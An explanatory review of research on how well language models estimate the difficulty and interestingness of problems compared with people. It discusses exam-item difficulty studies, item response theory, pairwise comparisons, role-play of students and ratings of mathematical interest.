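# Whether language models judge the difficulty and interestingness of tasks as people do

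## What it means to judge difficulty and interest well

Most tests of large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, measure whether the models can solve problems. A smaller body of research examines whether they can estimate how hard a problem is and tell whether it is worth anyone's time. People make both judgments constantly, and often badly. A teacher makes them when setting homework, an examiner when ordering the questions on an exam, and a doctoral student when choosing a topic.

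Language models are taking on some of this work. Exam boards would welcome the help, because measuring a question's difficulty usually takes a long time. In trials, more than 300 medical students had answered each of the US medical licensing exam questions used in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The lack of such data for newly written questions is known as the cold-start problem. Developers also use model judgements to filter machine-written maths problems before training on them. In research, *What makes a theorem interesting?* (Gangloff, 2026) argues that programs now produce conjectures and ideas faster than anyone can read them, so choosing among them has become the bottleneck. Newer discovery programs often ask a language model to choose, whereas early ones used hand-written rules for what counts as interesting.

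"Sizing up" a problem can mean several different things, as an example from the 2011 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the yearly contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians, shows. The problem starts with a finite set of points in the plane, no three on one line. A line through one of the points turns clockwise, like a windmill, until it meets another point, which becomes the new pivot, and so on forever. Contestants must prove that the starting point and line can be chosen so that every point serves as pivot infinitely often. One can ask how many contestants will solve this, whether a particular language model will solve it, and whether it is a good problem, worth setting and worth the hours. Answering any one of these questions helps surprisingly little with the other two.

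Sanderson and Verma (2019), in *The unexpectedly hard windmill question (2011 IMO, Q2)*, report that 22 of 563 contestants earned full marks on the problem, against 170 on Problem 5, which held the matching slot on the second day and should have been about as hard. The people who picked the problem had not expected this result. Its author, Smith, recalls in *The 2011 IMO in the Netherlands* that he tried it on a few trusted British experts and none of them solved it. It was nevertheless shortlisted as "C3", a label for an easy or easy-to-medium combinatorics problem. After a secret poll on difficulty and suitability, the national team leaders voted it in as a medium problem by 47 to 46. Goucher, a British contestant, suggests in *IMO 2011* (2011) that "C8" would have been fairer and points to the "deceptively simple proof".

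The proof is short. Suppose the number of points is odd, and start with a line that has as many points on its left as on its right. Each time the line changes pivot, the old pivot joins the side that the new one has just left, so the two counts never change. After half a turn, the line is parallel to its starting position and still splits the points evenly, so it is back on its starting point. Every other point has changed sides, so the line must have passed through it. (An even number of points needs a small adjustment.) Once you know this proof, it is hard to remember not knowing it. Sanderson heard the same thing from a former colleague at Khan Academy, an online school, who said that none of the exercise writers he had worked with could tell how difficult their own exercises were.

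So a model that agreed with the experts about how hard the windmill problem was would have been wrong too. The standard for difficulty has to be how people did on the test, because other people's guesses are also only predictions.

Whether a model can solve the problem is a separate question. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) uses the windmill as an example of a problem whose proof needs no prior knowledge and fits in a few sentences, but which solvers reach only by drawing, exploring and backtracking. *Diverse Inference and Verification for Advanced Reasoning* (2025) lists it among the problems its system did not handle. That system recast combinatorics problems as games or simulations, while the windmill requires an invariant, a quantity that stays fixed while everything else moves. Later that year, the system in *Aristotle* (2025) solved five of the six problems at the 2025 IMO.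 It missed the one most people thought hardest, as did the other gold-level AI systems, so people and models do sometimes struggle with the same problem. These results are old, and a current model might well print a correct windmill proof. But proofs have been on the web for years, so the model might be reciting one from memory, which would reveal nothing about how the problem feels to a seventeen-year-old.

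Sanderson and Verma call the problem beautiful, and Goucher calls it elegant. Goucher also records two reactions from Facebook. One writer ranked it the best combinatorics problem he had seen at the IMO, and a bronze medallist replied with an obscenity.

### Difficulty for people and for models

Human difficulty means how hard a task is for a stated group of people, estimated from their actual results. The share of people who get a question right is a start, but it mixes up the question with whoever happened to take it: a question that half of a strong class can answer is harder than one that half of a weak class can. Item response theory, a family of statistical methods from educational testing, deals with this by estimating the difficulty of the questions and the ability of the test-takers together, from the whole table of right and wrong answers. Its simplest form is the Rasch model:

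P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

The chance of a correct answer depends only on the gap between the test-taker's ability and the question's difficulty. It is 50% when the two are equal, 73% when ability is one unit higher, and 12% when ability is two units lower.

The windmill problem illustrates the size of these units. If all 563 contestants were equally able and only full marks counted as success, a 30% success rate would place Problem 5 about 0.8 units above their ability, and a 4% rate would place the windmill 3.2 units above it. The windmill would then be 2.4 units harder, so someone with a 50% chance of solving Problem 5 would solve the windmill about one time in twelve. The contestants actually differed in ability, and a fit that allowed for this would tend to widen the gap.

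The formula also assumes that if one question is easier than another for one person, it is easier for everyone. Only six contestants fully solved Problem 6 that year, so by the counts it was harder than the windmill problem, yet five of those six failed to get full marks on the windmill. A single number per question cannot represent such differences between people. A difficulty score for one population also does not carry over to another without further data, because "hard" for medical students and "hard" for the secondary-school pupils behind Easy2Hard-Bench's contest problems are positions on separate scales.

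Model difficulty means how hard a task is for a given model, measured as its failure rate over repeated attempts. Results can vary between attempts because models usually pick their words partly at random. If a model fails 14 of 20 attempts at a task, its difficulty for that model is 0.7. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, used 50 attempts per question for small models and 5 for a larger one that was expensive to run. Fewer attempts make the estimate less precise. For a question with a true difficulty of 0.5, the typical error is about 0.07 with 50 attempts and 0.22 with 5.

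Measured difficulty also depends on how success is counted. A model that is right on 30% of single attempts has an 83% chance of being right at least once in five. Which figure describes the task's difficulty depends on whether someone can recognise the right answer among the five. Li and colleagues instead treat about twenty models like a class of students and fit the Rasch formula to the models' answers. This gives a difficulty for models in general, which can hide large differences between models.

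### Order and level

Suppose a model states its chance of solving each of ten tasks, and then attempts each task 20 times.

| Task | Stated chance | Solved, out of 20 | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 35% | 1 | 5% |
| B | 40% | 2 | 10% |
| C | 45% | 3 | 15% |
| D | 50% | 4 | 20% |
| E | 60% | 6 | 30% |
| F | 70% | 8 | 40% |
| G | 80% | 10 | 50% |
| H | 85% | 11 | 55% |
| I | 90% | 12 | 60% |
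| J | 95% | 13 | 65% |

The model puts the tasks in exactly the right order, so the rank correlation is 1. Spearman's rank correlation measures how far two orderings agree, from −1 for a complete reversal to 1 for a perfect match. But the model overstates its chances by 30 points on every task, so it is poorly calibrated. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so a well-calibrated model succeeds 70% of the time on tasks it gives a 70% chance. This model succeeds 40% of the time on the task it gave 70%.

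Discrimination is the ability to tell positive cases from negative ones. It is usually measured by the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive case has a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. If a task counts as positive when the model solves it in more than half of its attempts, then H, I and J are positive. All three have higher stated chances than the other seven, so the AUROC is 1. If researchers could run only one attempt per task, the model might happen to solve D, G, I and J. Pairing each of these four with each of the six failures gives 24 pairs. The stated chances would put 20 of them in the right order, for an AUROC of 0.83. The AUROC would be lower because of luck in the single attempts, even though the model's estimates had not changed.

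A model that gave every task a 35% chance of success would be perfectly calibrated, since 35% of all the attempts succeed, but its AUROC would be 0.5. The first model is much more useful, because subtracting 30 points corrects its estimates, whereas no correction can extract an ordering from identical numbers. However, people would need to see some of the first model's results to know to subtract 30.

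Whether it matters more to get the order or the level of difficulty right depends on how the judgments will be used. An examiner arranging questions from easy to hard needs only the order, so Li and colleagues chose rank correlation, which is unaffected when every estimate is too high or too low by the same amount. It also works for tests that label difficulty only as easy, medium or hard. Someone deciding whether to let a model do a job unsupervised needs to know how hard the job is for it.

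### Interest has no success rate

Interestingness means how far people find a problem, result or task worth attention, whatever its difficulty. The two are loosely related. In *A Matter of Interest*, Mishra, Machino and colleagues (2025) asked 63 people recruited online to think about each of ten contest-style maths problems for at least a minute, then rate its interest and difficulty from 0 to 100. On average, a participant's difficulty ratings accounted for 47% of the variation in their interest ratings, so using difficulty as a stand-in for interest would miss about half of that variation.

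A proof or a problem's solution is elegant if it relies on a clean, unifying idea rather than brute calculation. Counting the points on each side of the line in the windmill problem is an example. Research taste is the ability to judge which questions and methods are worth pursuing before the results are in. It depends as much on estimating difficulty as on a sense of interest, because a fascinating question is a poor choice if nobody can make progress on it.

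Ratings of interest can't be calibrated the way forecasts of success can. If a model rates a task 80 out of 100 for interest, there is no event that should then happen 80% of the time. Researchers instead have to compare the rating with evidence from people, and they have used two main kinds.

One way to assess a model's ratings is to compare them with people's. Comparing only the averages hides disagreement of the kind that the windmill provoked. Suppose half of a group rates a problem 20 and the other half 80, while a model answers 50 every time. The averages match, but the model is 30 points away from every person's rating. Mishra and colleagues therefore also compare the spread of ratings, using the Wasserstein distance, which is the average number of points by which one set of ratings would have to move to turn into the other. In this example it is 30. They also compare reasons for finding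 a problem interesting. Forty-eight contestants at the 2024 IMO marked how much various qualities, such as a simple and elegant statement, make a problem interesting to them, and the models answered the same questions.

The other comparison is with what communities single out. Gangloff treats a theorem as interesting to mathematicians when they list it among the main results of a file, name it, state it in a paper's introduction or cite it later. This assumes that the more interesting a group finds a result, the more likely the group is to single it out. If so, the choices can be used to rank results by interest but not to assign them values, so this line of work reports AUROCs and not calibration. The advantage of this approach is that mathematicians made these choices in large numbers and with no researcher watching. But, as Gangloff acknowledges, people also single out results for other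 reasons, such as usefulness in teaching, and the record does not include the reason.

Human ratings are noisy, so even a flawless predictor would not match them perfectly. The noise ceiling, which is the agreement between two halves of the human raters, is a rough guide to how well any predictor can do. For average interest, Mishra and colleagues found that the averages from one half of the raters accounted for 72% of the variation in the other half's, with a 95% interval from 53% to 87%. For spread, the two halves were 9.5 points apart. A model that accounted for 70% of the variation in average interest would be doing about as well as a second panel of people. A model can exceed the ceiling without superhuman insight, because it is compared with the average of all the raters, which is steadier than the average of half of them. The standard correction for this, the Spearman–Brown formula,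 would raise 72% to roughly 92%. The study had only 18 problems, so neither number deserves much weight on its own.

### Four ways to draw a judgement out of a model

The simplest way to get a model's judgment of a task is to ask it for a rating. The set-up matters. Li and colleagues distinguish the model as observer, which rates a question with the correct answer in view, from the model as actor, which has to answer the question itself. Because a rating is text like any other the model writes, it may also reflect how people usually talk about such problems more than the particular problem being rated.

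A forced choice between two tasks prevents the model from rating everything 70, but the wording or order of the options can affect which task it picks.

A probe predicts a question's difficulty from a model's internal state instead of from what the model writes. As a model reads a question, each of its layers turns the text into a long list of numbers, called activations. Lugoloobi and colleagues record these numbers at the end of the question, before the model has written anything. The probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. The researchers fit the weights so that the sum comes as close as possible to the known difficulty of a set of questions, then test the probe on other questions. If it does well on those, and better than a similar predictor that uses only the length or vocabulary of the question, the activations contain information about difficulty. A probe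 alone cannot show whether the model uses that information when it answers. Researchers can fit a probe either to students' results, which reflect how hard the questions are for people, or to the model's own success rates, which reflect how hard they are for the model. Lugoloobi and colleagues find information about both in the same activations.

Finally, one can ask the model to propose tasks and have people judge them. This also tests how well the model writes problems, and a model might be good at judging problems but not at writing them, or the reverse. Mishra and colleagues collected problems from three models whose interest ratings ranged from fairly close to people's ratings to far from them. They removed the problems that made no sense and showed the rest to new participants, who did not know their source. The participants found all three models' problems about equally interesting,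 although with only 30 of them the study could easily have missed a modest difference.

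## Difficulty ratings compared with the results of human test-takers

Li and colleagues had 21 models rate the difficulty of exam questions that students had already answered, then checked whether the questions rated as hard were the ones students got wrong. They used four sets of questions: 667 from the US medical licensing exam (USMLE), 793 from Cambridge English reading tests, and 1,338 verbal and 1,385 maths questions from the SAT, a US college admissions test. The medical questions have a difficulty score based on the share of examinees who answered correctly, and the Cambridge questions have a score from item response theory. The SAT questions are only labelled easy, medium or hard. Each model saw a question with its correct answer, reasoned step by step, and rated its difficulty on that exam's scale.

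The rank correlation between the models' ratings and human difficulty averaged 0.28. If ratings and difficulties both roughly follow bell curves, a model with that correlation would pick the harder of two random questions about 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-4.1 did best, with an average correlation of 0.44, which corresponds to picking the harder question about 65% of the time. The table gives some of the other results, and its last column is from a role-play experiment described below.

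| Model | Medicine | Cambridge reading | SAT verbal | SAT maths | Mean | Mean after averaging over roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.51 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| GPT-5 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.09 | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.42 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
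| All 21 models | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

The models did worst on medicine. Xiong, Walker and Jiang (2026) point out in *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* that the rules for writing medical exams may be partly responsible. These rules forbid padding, misleading details and giveaways such as a correct option that is longer than the others, so a question's wording gives little sign of how hard it is.

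Li and colleagues conclude that larger and stronger models are not reliably better at judging difficulty. The weakest models' ratings had correlations near zero with the human results, so some ability seems necessary. But among models that could answer most of the questions, accuracy on the questions was a poor predictor of how well they rated difficulty. GPT-5 answered about 95% correctly, more than any other model, yet rated difficulty less well than the older GPT-4o.

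The ratings also bunched together at the easy end of the scale, which means that the models overestimated the students. Bunching can lower even a rank correlation, because a model that rates most SAT questions as easy leaves them tied, even if it could have ranked them more finely. This may be part of why GPT-5, which had the highest correlation on the medical questions, came third from last on SAT maths.

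*Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs* (Brant, Kühn and Pang, 2026) found the same bias towards "easy" on ENEM, Brazil's national high-school exam. Ten models, including OpenAI's o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, rated 1,031 questions from 1 to 10. The best models ranked the questions moderately well, but the ratings were systematically too low, and they were worse for questions with figures, which the models received as text. Some of the underestimate could come from the scale, because the researchers converted the official difficulties to the 1–10 range with their own formula, and a model has no obvious basis for giving a question of average difficulty a 5.5.

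In Li and colleagues' data, the models' ratings correlated more strongly with one another than with the students' results, especially among the stronger models. The models therefore share much of their error, so a second model's agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems. For SAT maths, the researchers averaged the models' ratings, starting with the best model and adding one at a time. The correlation with the students' results rose from 0.56 to 0.66 with 14 models, then fell. On the medical questions, it fell as soon as they added a second model. These figures are optimistic because the researchers used the students' results to decide which models to add first.

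### When models sit the exam

Another way to estimate a question's difficulty is to check whether models answer it correctly, rather than ask them how hard it is. Li and colleagues had the models take all four tests with the answers hidden, then estimated each question's difficulty by fitting the Rasch formula to the results. These estimates had rank correlations with human difficulty of 0.13 in medicine, 0.31 for Cambridge reading, 0.30 for SAT verbal and 0.39 for SAT maths.

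The main problem is that the models answer too many questions correctly. Each of roughly 500 of the 667 medical questions (76%) was solved by at least 90% of the models, so these questions look about equally easy, and the difficulty ranking depends mostly on the rest. Even among the third of medical questions that students found hardest, 70% were this easy for the models. There were almost no questions that students found easy and most models got wrong.

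Li and colleagues say that difficulty derived from the models' correctness matches difficulty for people even less well than the models' stated ratings do. This holds for GPT-4.1's ratings, but the average model's ratings only tie with the correctness measure, at 0.28 each. Because the correctness measure pools the answers of all 21 models, it is fairer to compare it with pooled ratings, which matched better on SAT maths (0.66 against 0.39). A model's ratings also poorly predicted which questions it would get wrong.

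Even when a model answers correctly, the probability it gives the correct option can indicate how difficult the question is. Xiong and colleagues tested this with 13 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on the USMLE questions and 528 questions from PANCE, the US licensing exam for physician assistants. The rank correlation between the correct option's probability and human difficulty reached 0.33 on USMLE and 0.39 on PANCE in absolute value, compared with at most 0.27 on either exam when answers were only marked right or wrong. The best results came from Mistral Small 3.1 and Llama 3.1 70B, neither of which is recent. The correlations for GPT-OSS 120B, a stronger model, were only 0.02 and 0.06.

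### Inferring human time from model failures

On longer tasks models still fail often, which gives this approach more to work with. Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, used models' successes and failures to estimate how long tasks take people. Their data covered software, machine-learning, office and cybersecurity tasks, and a pool of systems that ran from GPT-2 to Claude Opus 4.5. They fitted an extended version of the Rasch formula:

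P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a × (ability − difficulty)))

The extra number a, called the task's discrimination, measures how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones.

The research organisation METR had already published how long people with relevant expertise would need for 170 of the tasks. Liu and colleagues plotted the difficulties against the logarithm of those times and found that a straight line accounted for 81% of the variation. Each extra unit of difficulty multiplies the human time by about 2.26, so a task three units harder than a ten-minute task would take a person nearly two hours.

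With that line, Liu and colleagues can convert any task's difficulty into minutes, including tasks that nobody has timed. They checked the conversion on Cybench, a set of challenges from hacking competitions, which they had not used to draw the line. The estimates accounted for 45% of the variation in the time until the first human solution, and 92% of them were between half and double the real time. The 92% is less impressive than it sounds, because the two figures together suggest that the challenges took people fairly similar times. On a rough calculation, giving every challenge the same middling estimate would have put about 80% of the estimates within that range. Liu and colleagues also had to leave out challenges that no model solved, which probably include many of the longest.

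The BRIDGE paper compares its method with asking models directly. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 read each task description, along with some reference points for scale, and estimated how many minutes an expert would need. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues that annotators had sorted into four time bands, the two models' estimates bunched together and barely separated long tasks from short ones. BRIDGE's estimates matched the bands much better. On Cybench, the models ordered the tasks roughly correctly but consistently overestimated the times, the opposite of their error on exams. Part of the overestimate may arise because the recorded times are from whoever solved each challenge first, and a typical expert would be slower.

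However, BRIDGE's estimates take more work to produce. A model can rate a task from its description alone, but BRIDGE requires a range of models to attempt the task and at least one to succeed.

### Asking models to play students

Strong models may know too much to struggle where students do, so Li and colleagues tested whether the models could pretend to know less. They told each model in a sentence or two that it was a weak, average or good student, and had it take the exams again. Accuracy typically changed by less than one percentage point. When told they were weak students, GPT-5 still got 91% of the SAT maths questions right, compared with 92% normally, and GPT-4o did slightly better than usual on the medical questions.

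The researchers also had the models rate difficulty while playing these roles. Any single role could make the ratings better or worse, so they call simulation unreliable. But averaging a model's ratings over the roles raised the mean correlation from 0.28 to 0.35. GPT-4.1's correlation rose from 0.44 to 0.51, and GPT-5's from 0.34 to 0.47.

Both findings can be true if the roles work as repeated measurements. Every rating contains some random error, and averaging reduces it even if none of the roles resembles a real student. Li and colleagues explain the gain this way. On the SAT, averaging probably also helps by turning three-way labels into a finer scale, which breaks ties. GPT-5 gained 0.19 on SAT verbal and 0.15 on SAT maths but only 0.03 on the medical questions. It also gained 0.16 on the Cambridge questions, which already had a 100-point scale, so ties are not the whole explanation.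 Averaging the same number of ratings from the neutral prompt could show whether the roles add anything beyond the effect of averaging.

Role-play has worked much better for school maths. *Take Out Your Calculators* (Acquaye, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used 631 multiple-choice questions from the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which tests US pupils in grades 4, 8 and 12. Each simulated pupil had one of NAEP's four skill levels, which come with descriptions of what pupils at that level can do, and, in the main experiments, a first name. A simulated class was 25% "below basic", 35% "basic", 25% "proficient" and 15% "advanced". The share of the simulated class that got a question right correlated with the share of real pupils who did, at up to 0.75 in grade 4, 0.76 in grade 8 and 0.82 in grade 12. (These are ordinary correlations, but the rank correlations reported for individual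 models are similar.) When asked directly what percentage of pupils would succeed, the models gave poor estimates.

Those three figures are the best from many combinations of model, class size and naming scheme, so they would probably be lower on new questions. Still, Gemma 2 9B, a small open-weight model from Google, reached 0.69, 0.61 and 0.74 by itself.

Acquaye and colleagues think that models weaker at maths make better simulated pupils because their errors are more realistic. The Gemma models got between 56% and 83% of the questions right without role-play, whereas two Qwen models that got 93% right produced correlations between 0.51 and 0.62. But Llama 3 8B got 81% right and produced correlations of only 0.42 to 0.44, so being weaker at maths is not enough. The models may also have trained on NAEP's questions and results, which are published online. It is also unclear whether role-play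 would work for other kinds of student. When Brant and colleagues added cues about a student's background to their prompts, the models' ratings shifted only a little, and inconsistently.

### Comparing questions in pairs

Rating a question's difficulty from 0 to 100 requires information about how the scale relates to a particular group of students, but deciding which of two questions is harder doesn't. Xiong and colleagues showed six open-weight models two medical questions at a time and asked which one fewer examinees would answer correctly. They compared each question with at least 40 others and showed every pair twice, with the order swapped. If a model picked a different question the second time, each question got half a win.

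To turn these results into a single scale, the researchers used the Bradley–Terry model, which also serves to rank chess players from their games:

P(A judged harder than B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score of A − score of B)))

This is the Rasch formula with a second question in place of the test-taker. The scores that best fit all the comparisons become the difficulty estimates.

The best of the six models, Gemma 4 31B, judged only 64% of the pairs correctly. But its errors partly cancelled out. Its final scores had rank correlations with human difficulty of 0.42 on USMLE and 0.44 on PANCE, compared with 0.35 and 0.41 for its direct ratings. Across the six models and two exams, pairwise comparison beat direct rating in 11 of 12 cases. Xiong and colleagues also cite a 2024 experiment by Raina and Gales on reading questions, in which switching to pairwise comparison raised GPT-3.5's correlation from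 0.18 to 0.40.

Some of the pairwise method's advantage comes from repetition. Comparing each question with 40 others in both orders takes about 80 judgements per question, while the direct method takes one. With five comparison questions instead of 40, Gemma 4's pairwise correlation was 0.38 on USMLE, still above that of its direct ratings, and 0.40 on PANCE, slightly below it. A fair test would compare ten pairwise judgements with the average of ten direct ratings. Using more than 10 to 15 comparison questions improved the correlations little. More comparisons also did not make up for poor judgements, as Gemma 3's correlation on PANCE stayed at about 0.06 regardless of the number of pairs.

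### Newer models and training on real results

The newest model in Li and colleagues' experiments was GPT-5. In the companion study *What Makes Medical Examination Items Difficult?*, Xiong, Walker and Jiang (2026) had twelve models, some of them much newer, rate 201 of the USMLE questions and 158 from PANCE. Claude Opus 5 did best, with rank correlations of 0.44 for the USMLE questions and 0.49 for those from PANCE. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 0.39 and 0.42.

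GPT-5's correlation was 0.36 on all 667 USMLE questions, so the newer models look somewhat better, but the prompts and question sets differ and the samples are small. With 201 questions, the 95% interval around a correlation like theirs runs from about 0.33 to 0.55. Memorisation is unlikely to explain Opus 5's results, because it did at least as well on PANCE, whose difficulty figures have never been public, as on the USMLE questions, which have been public since 2024. A single rating from Opus 5 was also about as good as the best combination of pairwise comparisons, answer probabilities and other features that the same researchers built from open-weight models. They did not use Opus 5 for pairwise comparisons on the test questions, so it is unknown whether those would improve on its single ratings.

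The newer models' ratings are still too low. This time the models were told that 0 was the easiest question on the exam, 100 was the hardest, and the questions were evenly spread between them, so the average rating should have been near 50. GPT-5.6 Sol's averages were 19 on USMLE and 12 on PANCE, and Opus 5's were 25 and 20.

Results from human test-takers can correct this. Xiong and colleagues gave Opus 5 several hundred other questions from each exam with their measured difficulties and had it write a guide to what makes questions hard. In one of the guide's examples, examinees must pick which condition in a woman's long medical history rules out the copper contraceptive coil she wants. The answer is Wilson disease, a disorder of copper metabolism. The question takes little reasoning, but examinees who have never learned this link are likely to pick a more familiar risk. A related guide,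 for comparing PANCE questions in pairs, warns against treating a question as easy just because the fact it tests seems elementary to the model.

Opus 5's average USMLE rating rose from 25 to 39 when its prompt included the guide. The researchers also sorted the questions into five bands of difficulty and measured agreement with a kappa statistic, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa rose from 0.20 to 0.33. But all five commercial models ranked the questions by difficulty less accurately with the guide than without it on both exams, although Opus 5's rank correlation fell by only about 0.01.

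The alternative is to train a separate predictor on students' results, and how well this works depends a lot on the exam. Xiong and colleagues describe a study by Razavi and Powers in which a language model rated 5,170 maths and reading questions for kindergarten to fifth grade on a list of features that experts had helped to choose. Decision-tree models learned from real results how to combine these ratings, and their predictions correlated with measured difficulty at up to 0.87. Questions that span six school years may vary more in difficulty than those on a licensing exam, which would make a high correlation easier to reach. Trained predictors have done much worse on medical questions. A text model trained on 466 of the USMLE questions won a 2024 competition with a rank correlation of 0.25. An earlier system by Ha and colleagues, trained on 12,038 questions, reached an ordinary correlation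 of 0.32. Opus 5 did better than both without any training on the task.

For medical exams, the best current ratings are good enough to flag a new question that looks far too easy or too hard, or to provide a starting estimate that a small trial can refine. Xiong and colleagues suggest both uses but say the correlations are too low for ratings to replace trials. Newer models may do better. A model that rates difficulty poorly may still have the relevant information, because its activations can contain more information about difficulty than its written ratings do.

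A correlation of 0.44 with the students' results is far from a close match, but none of these experiments had teachers or examiners rate the same questions, so they don't show whether an experienced examiner would have done better. Li and colleagues cite earlier research in which experts' ratings agreed only weakly with measured difficulty, and the people who chose the windmill problem badly misjudged its difficulty.

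## Ratings of interest and elegance compared with people's

Ratings of interest, unlike ratings of difficulty, can only be checked against people's opinions, so it matters whose opinions they are. The 63 online participants in the maths study by Mishra and colleagues had studied maths at college, and the study notice had told people who don't enjoy maths not to take part. Each participant rated ten problems from a set of 18. Eight problems came from the AMC, a family of US school contests, and eight were variants that the researchers wrote by changing the numbers, the number of steps or the clarity of the wording. For example, one original asks for the tenth number when counting back from 100 by sevens, and its variant asks for the fifth. The other two, a demanding system of equations and "What is 28 + 13?", were controls. Twelve models rated the same problems, 20 times each.

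### Average interest

The models predicted people's average interest ratings fairly well. Depending on the model, its average ratings accounted for about 48% to 78% of the variation in people's averages (an R² of about 0.48 to 0.78). Mistral's models did best. The highest R² is a little above the noise ceiling of 0.72, but below the corrected ceiling of about 0.92.

An R² of 0.78 corresponds to a correlation of 0.88, twice GPT-4.1's correlation for exam difficulty. But this test was easier, because the set included at least one obviously dull problem, 28 + 13. A teacher choosing among contest problems that all look decent has a harder task. With only 18 problems, one extreme case can also raise the correlation a lot, and sixteen of the problems came in near-identical pairs.

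Models that were good at judging interest were not consistently good at judging difficulty. Most of Mistral's models matched people's difficulty ratings poorly, while most other families did better on difficulty than on interest. DeepSeek-R1 and the Qwen reasoning models did relatively badly on both.

### Spread, and whether a weak model captures it

People's ratings of the same problem varied a lot, and most models did not reproduce that variation. Mishra and colleagues measured the mismatch with the Wasserstein distance. For two sets of ratings of the same size, you sort each set, pair the ratings in order, and average the gaps. Suppose five people rate a problem 30, 50, 60, 70 and 90, and a model asked five times answers 65, 65, 65, 70 and 70. The gaps are 35, 15, 5, 0 and 20, so the distance is 15, although the two averages are only 7 points apart.

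The table gives this distance for some of the models, averaged over the problems. The researchers ran most models at two settings of temperature, which controls how random the choice of each word is. OpenAI did not allow users to change the temperature for GPT-5 and o3. The last column covers the link between interest and difficulty, discussed below.

| Rater | Distance from people, temperature 1.0 | Distance from people, temperature 0.3 | R² between own interest and difficulty ratings |
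|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 12.4 | 19.0 | 0.41 |
| Mistral 24B | 15.6 | 18.5 | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 16.4 | 17.5 | 0.90 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 18.3 | 19.5 | 0.87 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 21.1 | 21.4 | 0.62 |
| GPT-5 | 21.2 | – | 0.86 |
| o3 | 21.9 | – | 0.96 |
| People | 9.5 (between halves) | – | 0.47 (within each person) |

A distance of 21 is worse than it may look, because a program that printed the exact human average for every problem, with no spread in its ratings, would be only about 16 points away. That figure is a rough estimate, calculated from the distance between the human halves, of how far a typical person's rating was from the group's average for the same problem. Nine of the twelve models were at least 18 points away, so their ratings are probably not just too narrow but also often too high or too low, which R² does not measure.

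Mistral 7B, a small open-weight model from 2023, came closest to people. It was the only model whose 95% interval overlapped with the interval for the human halves. It may have learned the variety of human opinion from its training text, or its answers may just be erratic. The temperature results favour the second explanation. With less randomness, its distance from people rose from 12.4 to 19.0 and it was no longer the closest, while the distances of most other models changed by about a point.

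This isn't conclusive, because lowering the temperature narrows the spread of any model's answers, even when that spread reflects how people differ. A better test would check whether Mistral 7B's ratings vary most on the problems that people disagreed about most. If the variation were only noise, it would be about as wide for 28 + 13 as for a problem that half the participants loved.

### Pooling several models

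Mishra and colleagues also pooled the ratings of different models and compared each pool with people's ratings. They tried all 4,083 combinations of two or more of the twelve models. The closest pool, three Mistral models and o3, had a distance of 9.1, slightly less than the distance between the human halves. The farthest, GPT-5 with o3, had a distance of 20.6.

With so many pools and so few problems, some pool was likely to fit well by luck. The researchers checked for this by choosing the best pool on four-fifths of the problems and testing it on the rest. The best pool changed from one split to the next, but its average distance on the remaining problems was still 9.1. This doesn't mean that the pool matches people better than other people do. The human figure compares two groups of about 15 people for most problems, while the pool's 30 ratings were compared with those of the whole group,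 and small groups differ more by chance than large ones.

o3 was in all three of the best pools despite being the worst model by itself. This can happen when models err in different directions. If one model always rates a problem about 40 and another always rates it about 80, each is a poor match for a group of people whose ratings are split between low and high, but the two models' combined ratings resemble the group's. The combination can work even if neither model can predict that people will disagree, or which people will give which ratings.

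Mishra and colleagues recommend that discovery programs and research assistants draw on several models, where most now use one. Pooling does guard against adopting one model's quirks, but the experiment tested only whether pooled ratings match the spread of people's opinions, not whether they help in choosing good problems. A tutoring program, for example, should offer problems that a particular student will enjoy, and a mixture of ratings that resembles a whole class's doesn't identify those problems.

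It is also unclear whether a single model's ratings should vary as much as different people's do. Asking one model the same question 20 times is more like asking one person 20 times than like asking 20 people, and a person with settled tastes would give much the same answer each time. Mishra and colleagues leave open whether models should match the variety of human opinion and, if so, whose.

### Interest and difficulty

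People found some hard problems tedious and some easy ones charming. For individual people, the R² between ratings of interest and difficulty averaged only 0.47. The models' ratings of the two were much more closely correlated. Mishra and colleagues report an R² of 0.9 or more for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

Their appendix gives slightly lower values for two reasoning models, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS 120B. All but two of the six non-reasoning models (Mistral 7B and Llama 4 Scout) had values from 0.86 to 0.89, so reasoning seems to make little difference.

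The bigger problem is that the human and model figures are not comparable. The human figure is an average of R² values calculated separately for each person. The appendix labels the model figures "per-problem", which suggests that the researchers averaged each model's 20 ratings of a problem before calculating R². Averaging reduces random error, which raises the correlation. Suppose a single overall impression accounts for 69% of the variation in both a person's interest ratings and their difficulty ratings, and the rest is random. That person's R² would be 0.69 squared, or about 0.48. If you averaged the ratings of 20 such people, R² would be about 0.96, the same as o3's.

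Averaging alone probably doesn't produce the whole gap, because most models' ratings seem to vary little from one attempt to the next, which leaves little random error to remove. If this is true of o3, a single run would show almost as strong a link with people's ratings as the average of 20 does. Calculating R² within each run would settle how much of the gap comes from averaging.

The R² values also varied between people, with a standard deviation of 0.32. Interest and difficulty were very closely related for some participants and unrelated for others. R² doesn't show whether the relationship is positive or negative, so someone who loves hard problems and someone who can't stand them could both have an R² of 0.8.

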